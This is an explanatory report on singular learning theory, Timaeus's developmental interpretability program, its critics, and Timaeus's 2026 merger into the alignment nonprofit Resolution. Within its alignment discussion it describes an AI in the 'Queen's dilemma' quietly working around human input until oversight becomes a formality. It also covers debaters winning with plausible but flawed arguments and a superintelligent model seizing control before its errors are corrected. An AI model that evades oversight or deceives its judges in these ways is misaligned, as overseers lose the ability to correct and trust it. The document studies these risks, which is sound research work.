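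A shortcut that matters for alignment might fail only in rare situations, which would make the difference in average loss much smaller. With a difference of 0.0005 and the same coefficients, the right-hand side is 70,000 and the switch happens at about 965,000 samples. A difference 100 times smaller requires about 158 times as much data. If the training data contain no example on which the two solutions differ, the losses are equal and the switch never happens. More data of the same kind then make the problem worse, because the odds in favor of the shortcut grow in proportion to n^35.

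The formula also suggests that adding examples on which the shortcut fails would help. But developers can do this deliberately only if they know what the shortcut is, and a capable model may find one they have not thought of. *You Are What You Eat* illustrates this with the "Queen's dilemma", in which a superhuman AI has learned from its data that people make comparatively poor decisions. The AI never openly contradicts them, but it works around their input until their oversight is only a formality. The paper adds that developers who compress a model to run on a phone or a robot give up some accuracy for lower complexity, which favors simpler solutions, as the posterior does.

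All this describes a Bayesian learner. To apply it to real training, the paper assumes that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) at a given step favors the same solutions as the posterior at some number of samples, and that this number grows during training. As evidence, it cites an experiment in which small transformers first approached a simpler solution that generalized, then moved toward a more complex one that memorized the training tasks. A preference for simplicity is therefore harmful only where the intended behavior is the more complex option.

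The argument also requires the shortcut to have a lower LLC than the intended behavior, matching the everyday sense in which it is simpler. The LLC doesn't always match that sense. In the earlier model, whose single weight shifts the output between a simple function and a lookup table, the lookup table has the lower coefficient. The dataset also has to be small relative to the ratio on the right-hand side, because with enough data the intended solution wins. The argument is therefore strongest for behavior that the training data rarely test. The paper describes the theory's contribution here as a proof of concept, which seems right. The formula shows how a perfect specification could fail, but nobody has measured the two coefficients for a shortcut and an intended solution in a large model.

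Hoogland uses the history of steam engines to argue against relying on developers to find and fix bad shortcuts by trial and error. Engineers improved steam engines for decades without understanding heat, while raising pressures and temperatures beyond their experience. In 1817 a boiler explosion on a steam packet in Norwich killed ten people, and Parliament set up a committee on the safety of steam engines. The theory of heat came later and, in Hoogland's account, helped explain when machines fail.

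The story supports the claim that theory eventually becomes necessary when a technology goes far beyond familiar conditions, but it is a weaker guide to what to do first. The committee's practical recommendations were safety valves, pressure tests, and wrought iron instead of cast iron, and engineers could adopt all of them without thermodynamics. The comparison favors SLT only if researchers need the theory for advanced AI before a serious accident happens and can complete it in time.

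### Mathematicians and engineers in one organization

In its launch announcement, Timaeus proposed a "full stack" approach, with work ranging from pure mathematics to machine learning experiments. Mathematicians at universities could develop the theory while engineers elsewhere tested it, but SLT suits the combined approach because every prediction about trained networks needs an experiment, and the mathematicians may need to revisit the question after a surprising result.

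The hidden stages, for example, would have been hard to find without both engineers who could run the experiments and people who knew the theory and so had a reason to look for them.

The founders also presented the organization as a bet they could test cheaply. In their Manifund proposal, they asked for money to spend six months finding out whether developmental interpretability was viable. If it was, they expected it to produce new alignment techniques within two years and to become one of the main branches of technical alignment research within a few years. They did not tie the organization permanently to SLT. The launch announcement calls SLT and developmental interpretability the focus "for now" and commits Timaeus more broadly to using deep ideas from mathematics and the sciences.

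Another argument for the organization was that AI safety had too few senior researchers who could lead projects and supervise others. The young people in the field would eventually fill these roles, but the founders thought this would take too long and wanted to bring in established scientists. A mathematician or physicist can start on a hard problem about singularities or phase transitions without first becoming an expert in alignment. After its 2023 conference in Oxford, for example, Timaeus held a two-day program to introduce senior researchers to long-term open problems.

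Attracting more scientists to the study of neural networks could also speed up the development of more capable AI. The founders acknowledged this risk but replied that scientists were starting to think about AI's dangers anyway. They argued that outreach could change when those scientists began to contribute to safety and what they worked on.

For this to succeed, researchers who come for the mathematics have to end up working on problems that matter for alignment. Murfet, who knew SLT before he took an interest in AI risk, is one example. The position paper had eight authors, from five universities as well as Timaeus and the Gradient Institute, so the program could interest academics. But by February 2024 collaborating with professors had not given Timaeus enough research leaders of its own, and it still said its bottleneck was senior researchers who could set directions and lead projects.

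Combining theory and experiments in one organization also has to be worth more than scattered researchers' freedom to follow different ideas. Hiring specialists in one theory and writing software for it makes an organization more productive if the theory is right, but makes it harder to change course if the theory is wrong.

### Vanessa Kosoy's assessment

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician outside Timaeus who works on her own learning-theoretic approach to alignment, reviewed *Towards Developmental Interpretability* for LessWrong's 2023 review, in which users judge how well that year's posts have held up. She called the program one of the most interesting alignment agendas in existence. She thought few others try to understand deep learning "head on" with a powerful mathematical tool that might suit the task. She also praised the program's balance between theory and experiment, and thought it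 might become a bridge between theoretical and empirical alignment research more generally.

Her first reservation was that the post centers on phase transitions. She thought it should center on generalization, because SLT might explain why networks generalize whether or not transitions turn out to be important. Alignment methods have to keep working in situations that the training data did not cover, so researchers need to know what guarantees good generalization, or at least rules out catastrophic failures. More speculatively, she suggested that if people also learn in a way that generalizes like this, the same theory might help infer human values from human behavior, or at least define them well enough for theoretical work. Timaeus was already moving toward generalization. It had announced a research direction on the subject in February 2024, and in late 2024 Hoogland told Filan that developmental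 interpretability was only one part of applying SLT to alignment.

Kosoy also named two gaps in the theory. The first is how SGD relates to ideal Bayesian inference, which no computer can carry out exactly at realistic scale. She suggested extending SLT to SGD or to another practical algorithm, perhaps a sampling method that approaches Bayesian inference if it runs long enough. Some geometric quantity might then determine how long the method takes, much as the learning coefficient determines how many samples a learner needs.

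Singular learning theory also lacks an account of what makes neural networks special. Watanabe's theorems apply to singular models in general, most of which do not learn language or play chess. Kosoy wondered whether some universal property explains why transformers, or something like them, are about as good as a learning system can get. Alternatively, researchers might show that the learning coefficient of a particular architecture agrees with other, independently justified measures of simplicity. That would address the problem of the simple lookup table.

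Kosoy described her reservations as minor, but the position paper's argument about shortcuts needs both missing pieces. The first would carry the result over from the posterior to real training, and the second would ensure that a low learning coefficient means simplicity in the relevant sense. With both in place, she wrote, SLT would be the theory for understanding deep learning, and maybe learning in general.

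## The case against relying on one mathematical framework

Kosoy treated the gaps in singular learning theory (SLT) as future work. Other researchers saw the same gaps as a reason to expect much less from the theory, or to doubt that a safety organization should depend on it.

### Why networks generalize

Joar Skalse, an alignment researcher who had attended the 2023 summit, argued in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) that SLT does not explain generalization, the ability of a trained network to do well on data it has not seen. A polynomial of degree 500,000 fitted to 50,000 points will probably predict new points badly, but a neural network with 500,000 weights trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits usually classifies new digits well. Redundant weights do not account for the difference, because the same network can often learn the correct labels for the training images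 together with random labels for the test images. It can therefore express functions that fit the training data but fail elsewhere, so training must favor some of the functions that fit over others, a tendency called the network's inductive bias.

Skalse rejected a step in SLT's apparent explanation for this bias, the step from a low local learning coefficient (LLC) to a simple function. In that explanation, the posterior favors solutions with a low LLC, which have fewer effective parameters, and this suggests a simpler function that generalizes better. As a counterexample, Skalse constructed a learner with 15 parameters that produces polynomials of degree four or less, and gave it a single data point, which infinitely many such polynomials fit. The learner's parameters can move in more directions without changing a complicated solution than without changing a simple one. The complicated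 solution therefore has the lower LLC, and the posterior favors it.

Commenters found two mistakes, which Skalse corrected, but his general point does not depend on them. Even a model with a single weight can give a lookup table a lower LLC than a simple function, as in the earlier example. A Bayesian learner's inductive bias comes from its prior and its parameter-function map, the rule that assigns a function to each setting of the weights. Watanabe's theorems hold for a very wide range of both, so they cannot on their own explain why a neural network generalizes and an equally singular polynomial learner does not.

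Murfet replied that the LLC was never meant to measure the intrinsic complexity of a function. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function, comes close to such a measure. The LLC measures how hard it is, in a given model, to make an almost correct setting of the weights slightly more accurate. In some models this may be easy near a complicated function and hard near a simple one. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) had already noted that the learning coefficient of a singular model depends on the model, the true distribution and the prior.

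This reply defends the theorems, but Murfet agreed that they do not fully explain generalization. He said that SLT comes close to explaining how a model with too many parameters can generalize at all, provided that several assumptions hold, but that it does not answer the harder question of why neural networks in particular generalize on the data people care about. Skalse answered that this was exactly his criticism. Murfet added that he had met people at the Berkeley meeting who thought SLT had answered the harder question, and he accepted that some introductions to the theory had encouraged the mistake.

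They still differed over how much SLT contributes to the harder problem. For weights drawn from the posterior, the theory gives an expected error on new data of roughly

L₀ + (λ + ν)/n

where L₀ is approximately the loss at the solution, λ is the learning coefficient and n is the number of samples. The remaining quantity, ν, is the singular fluctuation, which depends on how the losses on individual samples vary under the posterior. Murfet considered it progress to replace the question of why networks generalize with the question of why L₀, λ and ν are low for networks trained on natural data. Skalse agreed that the step was not trivial but expected more from studying the parameter-function map directly.

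One commenter sketched why λ might track simplicity in neural networks. Suppose a three-neuron network generated the data, and a four-neuron network has to learn them. If two of the four neurons have the same input weights, the learner can shift output weight from one to the other without changing the function. If the spare neuron's input and output weights are all zero, either set can change while the other stays at zero, and the function again stays the same. These freedoms lower λ, and they disappear if the data need four neurons. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* reports the same pattern in experiments with small networks, where λ rose with the complexity of the true distribution relative to the model. Skalse called his polynomial example pathological and thought that a low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks. He objected that this is an extra assumption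 about networks, not a result of SLT.

His own explanation has a similar gap. He argued that randomly chosen weights are exponentially more likely to produce simple functions than complex ones, and that gradient descent resembles random sampling from the weights that fit the data. If so, the mathematics of SLT is unnecessary. Another commenter pointed out that complex functions can occupy only a limited share of weight space under any simple parameter-function map, including the maps of polynomial learners that generalize badly. The argument therefore doesn't explain why neural networks generalize better. Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, suggested that the post should have begun with a table comparing what people want from a theory with what SLT currently provides.

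The difference between the LLC and program length may also matter for alignment. Some researchers have assumed that training favors short descriptions when reasoning about which dangerous systems it might produce. Murfet told Filan that this assumption misdescribes what the posterior favors. Studying Turing machines with random errors, he and a student found that the posterior also favors programs that tolerate errors, because a short program is of little use if a single error ruins it. He speculated that "backup heads", components of language models that take over when another component fails, reflect a similar bias.

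### Infinite data and exact singularities

Skalse also objected that SLT describes learning in the limit of infinite data, where classical theory already guarantees that any sufficiently well-behaved learner generalizes. Murfet replied that only experiments can show how much data the formulas need. The free energy formula had worked surprisingly well with few samples in a toy model, but he considered it an open question whether it does for large language models.

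Dmitry Vaintrob, who has worked on the LLC in networks that learn modular addition (addition on a clock face), took this objection further in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. He argued that the singular limit may fail to describe real networks even if they learn in a perfectly Bayesian way. One reason is that singularities are fragile. For example, if a single weight w has the loss w⁴ + 0.001w², the quadratic term dominates very close to zero, so the true λ is 1/2. But it dominates only where the loss is below about 10⁻⁶, a precision that the posterior reaches at about a million samples. With a few thousand samples, the weight behaves as if λ were 1/4, so the theorem is correct but doesn't yet describe this learner. Vaintrob noted that in a model with many parameters, the number of samples needed to guarantee the prediction can grow exponentially in the worst case.

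He gave two examples in which he thinks the theory fails at ordinary scales. The first is modular addition, where physicists' methods for systems with many interacting parts predict a leading term in the free energy that is not a rational number, whereas a learning coefficient is always rational. The other is approximating a large weight matrix by a product of two smaller ones. SLT makes a sharp prediction if some of the matrix's singular values, which measure its strength in different directions, are exactly zero and the rest are clearly larger. In trained networks, most singular values fall off gradually, with no gap separating the small ones from the large ones.

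Vaintrob called Timaeus's experimental results very good, and argued that they measure quantities from thermodynamics, such as free energy and heat capacity, that make sense without singularities. If he is right, Timaeus's tools could remain useful even if the theory that inspired them fails, and their success would be weak evidence for that theory.

### From the posterior to gradient descent

Watanabe's law that the excess error is about λ/n applies to a learner that averages the predictions of all possible settings of the weights, in proportion to their posterior probability. Engineers instead run gradient descent and use the one setting it reaches. To connect the two, someone would have to show that the settings that many training runs reach are distributed roughly like the posterior. Murfet told Filan in 2024 that nobody had done this and he did not expect a solution soon.

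Despite his criticism, Skalse did not consider this a serious problem, because he thought experiments had shown that gradient descent is quite similar to Bayesian sampling. Murfet thought the gap between them was probably larger than Skalse did. A commenter on Skalse's post sided with Murfet because networks that can learn a general rule for modular addition sometimes memorize the examples instead. Skalse replied that the memorizing solution also has some posterior probability, so some training runs should find it. To test the similarity, researchers could check in a small network whether training runs find that solution about as often as the posterior predicts.

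The LLC still applies when the learner changes, because it describes how the loss responds to changes in the weights near a solution. That response depends on the loss landscape, not on how the network reached the solution. Murfet expected that if the LLC kept matching structures that researchers could confirm by other means, the missing proof would come to seem "a little bit academic".

Some predictions about the order of learning may also carry over. Deep linear networks that start from very small weights tend to learn a crude approximation first and then add one independent direction at a time, so their LLC rises in steps, as SLT predicts for the posterior. Murfet also thought the theory could make testable predictions about which of two similar solutions training reaches when one is simpler and the other more accurate. In the toy model he and his colleagues studied, gradient descent appeared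 to favor the same solution as the posterior.

He was less hopeful about solutions that lie far apart, because the choice between them depends on the whole path of training. The starting weights are another difficulty. In deep linear networks, large and tiny starting weights lead to quite different kinds of learning. The closest Bayesian counterpart of the starting weights is the prior, but it affects only a term in the free energy that does not grow with the sample size n. Murfet said he had not thought about the problem before Filan raised it, but he guessed that this term might still explain the effect at ordinary sample sizes.

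The gap therefore weakens some of Timaeus's arguments more than others. Researchers can use the LLC to follow a network's development without assuming that training approximates the posterior. The argument about simple shortcuts needs that assumption, however, and a shortcut and the intended solution may well be far apart.

### When an S-shaped curve is a phase transition

A commenter on Timaeus's launch announcement asked whether anyone had established that phase transitions occur in networks larger than toy models. Many loss curves stay flat, drop quickly and flatten again, but a mechanism much simpler than a phase transition can produce this S shape, as it does in the toy network with two weights. The commenter suspected that induction heads form similarly, from several parts that are of little use until the others are in place. A physicist would expect a phase transition to involve a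 change in the minima of an energy function, and this process need not involve one.

Murfet agreed that examples of this kind are dynamical phase transitions, and said deep learning researchers had no agreed formal definition of the term. He conceded that nobody had yet established Bayesian phase transitions in networks larger than toy models, although he was reasonably confident they exist. The commenter asked researchers to state which meaning they intend, because a claim about what causes an S-shaped curve needs more evidence than the curve itself.

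The demand for further evidence is fair, since both explanations predict the same curve. Murfet's proposed test, which compares the LLC before and after the transition, could provide that evidence, but it is harder to apply than it sounds. The theory behind the LLC estimate assumes a minimum, and in the network with two weights, the early plateau surrounds a saddle, a level point from which the loss falls in some directions.

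In large models the loss usually falls smoothly, without obvious plateaus. Murfet told Filan that this is because a large model learns many things at once. While one structure is on a plateau, another part of the model may be steadily memorizing the names of US presidents, so the total loss keeps falling. Transitions would then be confined to some of the weights or some of the data. If he is right, a smooth loss curve is not evidence against transitions, but researchers need more detailed measurements than the total loss to find them.

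Another commenter worried that a detector of transitions would fire all the time. Murfet expected transitions to vary in scale. The start of in-context learning, where a model begins to use earlier text to improve its later predictions, changes how the whole network computes and is comparatively easy to find. Other transitions are small, such as a network packing a few more features into the same set of neurons. He did not expect to detect too many of these, because they are hard to see.

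Murfet pointed out that the scale of the transitions could defeat the program. There might be a few large transitions that researchers could find without new theory, and then a gap before the very small ones. If all the transitions that matter for alignment were small, finding them might take enormous amounts of computation or much more sophisticated ideas.

### The neural tangent kernel as a precedent

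Adam Gleave of the research organization FAR.AI raised a more general doubt in a 2024 comment on *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, a second funding proposal from Timaeus on Manifund. He had seen elegant approximations, such as the neural tangent kernel, turn out not to explain very much, so he wanted stronger evidence before accepting SLT.

The neural tangent kernel describes how a network trains as its layers become infinitely wide. With suitable starting weights, each weight then barely moves during training, and learning reduces to a form of linear regression on fixed features. The mathematics is exact in that limit, but real networks learn new features, which is much of what a theory of deep learning has to explain.

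SLT does not assume that the weights stay near their starting point, so it avoids that failure. It could still fail in a similar way, because its theorems are also exact in a limit, that of unlimited data for a fixed network. Murfet told Filan that SLT is the deeper and more rigorous theory, but Gleave's doubt was about how much a theory explains, which rigor does not settle. Although the study of very wide networks fell well short of explaining deep learning, Murfet said it had taught engineers how to choose learning rates and other settings, and was probably the main success of deep learning theory so far.

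Gleave said he had not evaluated Timaeus's research in depth and did not understand SLT well enough to judge it. He was impressed by how much the team had produced, and he expected that if the approach proved a dead end, Timaeus would eventually recognize this and turn to something else. He was not a disinterested judge, since he advised Timaeus informally about once a month and his organization ran the shared office where Hoogland worked.

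### Could the theory speed up dangerous AI?

A theory of how data shape a network would help anyone who trains networks. Developers build capabilities and shape values with the same methods, as Hoogland pointed out in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*. If researchers learn to work out which data would produce the structure they want, developers could use that knowledge to make models more capable as well as better aligned.

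Murfet thought the danger depends on what it takes to build much more powerful systems. If developers can do it mainly by scaling up existing methods, a little extra theory makes hardly any difference. If they first need a deeper understanding of learning, SLT might provide it and lead to better architectures. Filan added that alignment might also be stuck for lack of theory. If only alignment is stuck, theoretical research is clearly valuable, and if only capabilities are, it is harmful. If both are stuck or neither is, its value depends on whether alignment or capabilities would benefit faster.

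In May 2024 Murfet believed that capabilities progress had needed essentially no theory, while alignment might need a lot. He said it would be embarrassing to face disaster and then find that a small number of people thinking hard for a few years could have prevented it. He also said he didn't have a very systematic way to weigh the risk, and would reconsider if capabilities plateaued and theory seemed likely to restart progress.

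In its launch announcement, Timaeus promised "institutional forms" for handling the risk of advancing AI capabilities by the end of its first research sprint. A commenter who asked about publication was told that Timaeus did not publish by default and decided project by project. At the time, it judged that its current projects posed no significant risk. By its 2024 proposal, Timaeus instead aimed to publish in major conferences and journals unless the risk of advancing capabilities weighed against it in a particular case. Timaeus promised a risk assessment for each project, but the proposal gave no criteria and did not specify who would decide. Such a policy relies almost entirely on the judgment of people who want their research to succeed and be read.

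### The cost of changing course

Gleave reasonably expected Timaeus to abandon a research direction that wasn't working. Its founders had never committed it permanently to SLT, and in 2026 it merged into an organization that works on several theories. But people find it harder to recognize that a research direction has failed when their careers depend on it. In its first progress report, Timaeus accepted that its basic science should count only as far as it helps with alignment. It expected to know by mid-2024 whether some of its more ambitious goals, such as finding circuits automatically, were feasible, but it did not specify a result that would count against SLT as a whole.

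If Vaintrob is right that the measurements do not depend on singularities, Timaeus's sampling software and experience running it at scale would still be useful under another theory. Expertise in the geometry of singularities would transfer less easily, and it was scarce to begin with. In 2024 Murfet could name only three people, including himself, with a strong background in geometry who were working on SLT.

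Timaeus's reputation is harder to change. Vaintrob referred to it as the organization that "does SLT", and warned that people who believe everything is singularities can miss useful work that starts from the high dimension of the loss landscape. Such a reputation attracts staff and collaborators who already favor the theory, leaving fewer people inside to argue against it. It also makes ambiguous results harder for outsiders to judge. When Timaeus found gradual changes and began to speak of stages instead of transitions, it may have been following the evidence, but a group reluctant to give up its theory could have changed its terms in the same way.

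## The case for many research bets in one organization

In June 2026 Timaeus's leaders and researchers from the alignment team of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) founded the nonprofit Sequent, soon renamed Resolution. They kept singular learning theory (SLT) as one of several lines of research, so the organization does not depend on one theory. In its launch announcement, Resolution wrote that it knew of no approach that was highly likely to succeed on its own, so it would pursue many at once.

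### The founders and their aim

The announcement names seven founders. Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi came from Timaeus, and Geoffrey Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau came from AISI. Irving had been AISI's chief scientist. Before that he worked at Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind, where he helped establish reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as the main alignment technique. Holness-Tofts had led strategy and operations for AISI's £30 million Alignment Project, according to the MATS profile *Alex Holness-Tofts*. Research strategy was one reason for the timing, but Irving told 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit with a podcast, that he left AISI for family reasons, to move back to the United States.

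The organization was called Sequent for two weeks. A friend and former colleague of the founders had launched a startup with the same name about a month before they launched theirs. The organization said its new name, Resolution, refers to a method of generating proofs in logic and to the resolution of singularities, the geometric procedure Watanabe used to derive the learning coefficient.

Resolution wants "higher confidence" in alignment. Developers can observe that a model behaves well in training and in tests, but they also need a reason to expect good behavior on long tasks in the world, where they have less control. A better science of deep learning might provide one by letting researchers rule out some outcomes based on what they know about the training data and the optimizer. Another could come from an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training method's chance of producing unsafe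 behavior falls to a tolerable level with enough training time and data. Resolution does not expect to prove this for neural networks. It plans to prove guarantees under simplifying assumptions and then bring actual training as close to those assumptions as it can. SLT is part of the scientific work, and Irving's earlier research on debate between AI systems is part of the work on guarantees.

### Knobs and settings

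The founders' main example of why they joined forces is that SLT might provide the "knobs" of training (when to intervene to influence a model most) but not the "settings" (what behavior to aim for).

Resolution's own research illustrates the difference. Reward models, which score a language model's answers during RLHF, tend to favor long and heavily formatted answers. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) used SLT to calculate how much weight each training example should get to reduce this bias in a reward model. SLT did not define what counts as bias, so they relied on a benchmark with labeled right and wrong answers and aimed to improve performance where the wrong answer is longer or more elaborately formatted.

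People may be unable to write such a benchmark for a superintelligent system, because they could not reliably tell its good answers from its bad ones. Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise AI systems in that situation, usually with help from other AIs. In debate, for example, two models argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge. If scalable oversight works, it could supply the settings that SLT lacks.

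Scalable oversight has gaps too. Irving described experiments at OpenAI in which Beth Barnes had people debate physics problems before a judge who did not know the answers. One winning strategy was to present a long, plausible argument containing a mistake that neither debater could find. The honest debater might suspect a flaw, but the liar could reply that a real flaw would be easy to point out. Irving knows of no good solution and expects the problem to affect other oversight methods. Whether a model argues this way depends partly on the rules of thumb it picks up in training, and the founders hope learning theory can explain which ones it is likely to learn.

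Learning theory might also show where training on a debate game ends up. The game may have a safe equilibrium, in which honesty is the best strategy for both sides, but this is useless if training never reaches it. Irving pointed out that a Go program trained against a single weak player learns tricks that beat that player and then loses badly to strong ones.

The founders' comparison with knobs described the scope of the theory rather than a failed prediction, since a measure of a network's structure could never have told anyone which values the network should have. The comparison also depends on the knobs working. If researchers cannot use the local learning coefficient (LLC) to tell when to intervene in a large model, better oversight will not fix that.

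### How many bets have to succeed

Resolution argues that all its bets could fail, but that success in any one would increase confidence in alignment. If six lines of research each have an independent 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47 percent.

The odds are lower if a solution needs several research areas to succeed at once. When 80,000 Hours asked Irving which technique would probably work, he named a combination of scalable oversight, learning dynamics and personas (clusters of related traits in a model's behavior). If all three areas have to succeed and each has an independent 50 percent chance, the combined chance is 12.5 percent.

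The founders answer that combining areas makes success in each easier, because a partial result in one can fill a gap left by another. For instance, SLT would not have to explain why networks generalize if it only had to show which period of training should get the most supervision. This is plausible, but so far it is based on the founders' experience of working together and a few proposed combinations. They have not yet demonstrated a method that closes such a gap.

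The bets are not independent either. Irving's most likely scenario is that superintelligence arrives within two to three years, and if no theory is ready by then, the theoretical bets all fail together. Asked whether Resolution would put everything into its best bet if time were running out, he gave three reasons not to:

- Extra spending on one area brings diminishing returns, so the same money usually does more good in several areas.
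- People will probably still disagree about how much time is left a week before someone trains a superintelligent model.
- Researchers need to know that the organization will not suddenly drop them, especially if their own work is helping to automate research.

Diminishing returns are also an argument against an organization with only one theory, unless its leaders are very confident in it.

### Why separate nonprofits were not enough

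The founders think it would be too slow for several small organizations to pursue the same bets and exchange results. If groups share ideas every six months and superintelligence is three years away, they get six exchanges. Researchers working together in one building can have that many conversations in a week.

The founders also want AI systems to do much of the research, which is expensive. It takes engineers to build the tools, processors to run experiments, and many tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for the use of their models. Developers may also withhold their newest models from outsiders who lack strong security. A large organization can build one secure system for all its teams, and it gives funders a single large project to support. According to the launch announcement, no theory nonprofit has affected how deep learning works at the frontier.

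Joining an AI company would have solved the problems of access and security. The founders stayed outside partly because they "might need to yell" if they find alignment harder than developers assume. They also thought that safety research at the companies had narrowed to too few bets, most of them purely empirical. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed about independence, writing in *Import AI 461* that organizations like Sequent improve the chances of better alignment techniques while staying free to raise the alarm about the companies.

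### Research areas and directors

Irving listed six initial areas in his interview:

| Area | What it studies |
|---|---|
| Learning theory | How networks learn and generalize; includes SLT |
| Scalable oversight | How to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot judge unaided |
| Complexity theory | How agents with little computing power relate to agents with much more |
| Personas | How traits in a model's behavior are linked, and how training changes them |
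| Agent foundations | How minds reason about themselves, change themselves and deal with other agents |
| Philosophy | Conceptual questions that affect the other areas |

The launch announcement also mentioned game theory and heuristic arguments, which include methods for estimating the probability of rare behavior. It did not specify which areas Resolution would cover itself and which it would leave to partner organizations.

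Personas show how these areas might overlap. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code, it also began to praise dictators, which suggests training had linked the two traits. Irving wants to know how such links form and whether they survive further training. One of his proposals closely resembles Timaeus's original program. Researchers would train a small model along many branching paths, save perhaps 1,000 checkpoints, and map the points where training can turn toward good or bad behavior. Developers could then focus on those points.

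Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff by mid-2028, many in Berkeley and others remote, in places such as London and Melbourne. It calls its structure federated, meaning that a handful of research directors have substantial control over the direction, culture and hiring of their own areas, and all report to Irving. The founders hope this will keep the focus and strong leadership of small teams. The areas will depend on which directors join, and Irving said they need not be equal in size, since even a few people can make a useful team.

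An early example is the Agent Foundations team, with Jeremy Gillen, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. It continues the tradition of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older alignment nonprofit, and its methods have little to do with SLT. Gillen wrote in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that this research, like most AI safety work, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon. The team doesn't consider joining Resolution an endorsement of everything else the organization does. A federated organization can accommodate that much disagreement, and a team that expects to need a long time is a reasonable hedge in case Irving's short forecast is wrong. But teams that keep their own culture and priorities may have less of the close exchange that was supposed to justify a single organization.

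### One funder for every bet

After the renaming, Resolution announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. The base is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on hiring success and computing needs. The founders had initially hoped to raise $100 million to $150 million, so the base alone is within that range. The money pays for salaries well above nonprofit and academic norms, for tokens, and for small and medium-sized experiments, but not for large training runs.

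Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder to start with. If it loses confidence in the organization or changes its priorities, every research area is at risk, however different their theories are. Separate nonprofits could have had separate funders. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. Resolution welcomed the speed as a sign that philanthropy can now move fast, but six weeks gave the funder little time to examine a portfolio whose contents still depended on future hires.

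Resolution replies that the arrangement is temporary. It intends to raise larger sums from a mix of sources once it can show that partly automated research works, and it said at launch that it might need at least ten times its initial budget. It expects much more money for AI safety to come from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who grow rich when Anthropic goes public. These donors would reduce its dependence on Coefficient Giving, but they might also make it harder to "yell", because their wealth would come from the companies that Resolution wants to be free to criticize.

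### Competition for senior researchers

The founders themselves raised another objection, that Resolution may worsen the shortage of experienced research leaders by competing for the same people as other organizations. It can pay them more than most nonprofits can, and it has a strong incentive to recruit them because part of its grant depends on successful hiring.

At launch, it also did not plan to hire people who still needed substantial mentoring. The founders acknowledged that this might reduce opportunities for younger researchers, which they called unwelcome because new ideas often come from contact between generations. Gillen's team has since said it plans to hire interns and junior researchers after recruiting more experienced people.

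To limit the harm, Resolution promises to publish openly by default after checking for dangerous uses, to share its automation tools where security allows, and to urge funders to support smaller organizations. The grant also includes a small budget to fund other alignment researchers. These measures help organizations that lack money or tools, but they do not replace a research leader who has left.

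Whether Resolution takes much talent from the rest of the field therefore depends on where its staff come from. Irving hopes to attract strong mathematicians, computer scientists and physicists, including people who have never worked on alignment. Those newcomers would add to the supply of alignment researchers, but the five members of the Agent Foundations team were already in the field. Resolution was also short of senior managers. After the grant, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* carried its call for an operational co-founder to work with Irving while the organization grew quickly.

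### Doubts about automated research

The plan depends heavily on automation, because Resolution expects most of its impact to come from using AI systems at scale. The founders said it was worth trying now because AI systems that write code had improved quickly since late 2025 and could therefore run experiments, and because models had begun to produce new mathematics, including a disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry.

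Irving thinks theory is easier to automate than experimental research because a computer can check a proof. Experiments separately test whether the theory describes real systems. An idea that passes both tests is less likely to be wrong, which lets people supervise more machine research at once.

But researchers can prove a theorem and still have defined the problem incorrectly. The founders admit that their theories will be toy models and that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. In SLT, for example, a machine might prove a new theorem relating gradient descent to the posterior, but researchers would still have to find out whether its assumptions hold for a large language model. Irving expects faster progress where the mathematics is shallow, and said that decades of very deep theory-building would be "very rough".

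Irving also discussed *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper he had helped to publish. He said mistakes are easier to recover from in capabilities research than in alignment research. If developers train a model badly and it turns out weak, they eventually notice and try again. But if they misjudge the alignment of a superintelligent model, it might take control before they can correct the error. Experiments on today's models may not reveal this danger, because the models are not yet capable enough for it to appear.

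The founders say they are not confident that automation will work in time, even if the AI systems are not scheming against them. They respond by studying its failures alongside its successes, and argue that a portfolio helps because a team in one area may notice an obstacle that others have missed. Irving wants the organization to celebrate negative results as much as positive ones, as complexity theorists do when they prove that a whole class of methods cannot solve a problem.

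Automation might also speed up the development of dangerous AI. Gillen worried about this before joining. His best guess is that Resolution will only make good use of existing models and will avoid research that might improve general capabilities. He was also unsure how much automation would help his own team.

### What became of the SLT program

The merger ended the only organization that had made SLT its main work. Donors could decide whether to fund Timaeus based on what they thought of the theory. At Resolution, SLT work shares a grant with other research, and outsiders will find it harder to see what a given amount of money paid for. But the SLT researchers now have colleagues who prefer other theories and can argue with them.

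The founders' answer to the loss of independence is the research directors' autonomy. SLT research also continues elsewhere. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), Ji, Wang and Sun, three computer scientists at the University of California, Los Angeles, compared measurements from SLT with a circuit they had identified separately in a public language model. Their paper shows that others can adopt and adapt the methods, though one university project does not replace an organization with its own engineers.

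Neither of Resolution's two announcements gives SLT's share of the staff, budget or computing, and Irving didn't give it in his interview. The launch announcement lists SLT under learning theory, beside "other deep learning theory" and computational mechanics, a theory of how systems predict. Four of the seven founders came from Timaeus, so SLT was more prominent in the founding team than in the list of areas. SLT's share of the staff is likely to shrink as teams such as Agent Foundations join.

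Resolution's publications show that the work continued. *Patterning in Practice*, from September 2026, has three authors, all at Resolution, who describe it as the first use of their method beyond small models and synthetic tasks. In *Interpretability for Turing Machines*, from the same month, Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues (2026) tested whether the loss landscape reflects a program's inner workings. They studied 38,019 very simple programs that give the same answers on a set of test strings but may reach them in different ways. Measurements of the landscape around each program distinguished programs that keep accepted and rejected strings on different paths from those that mix them.

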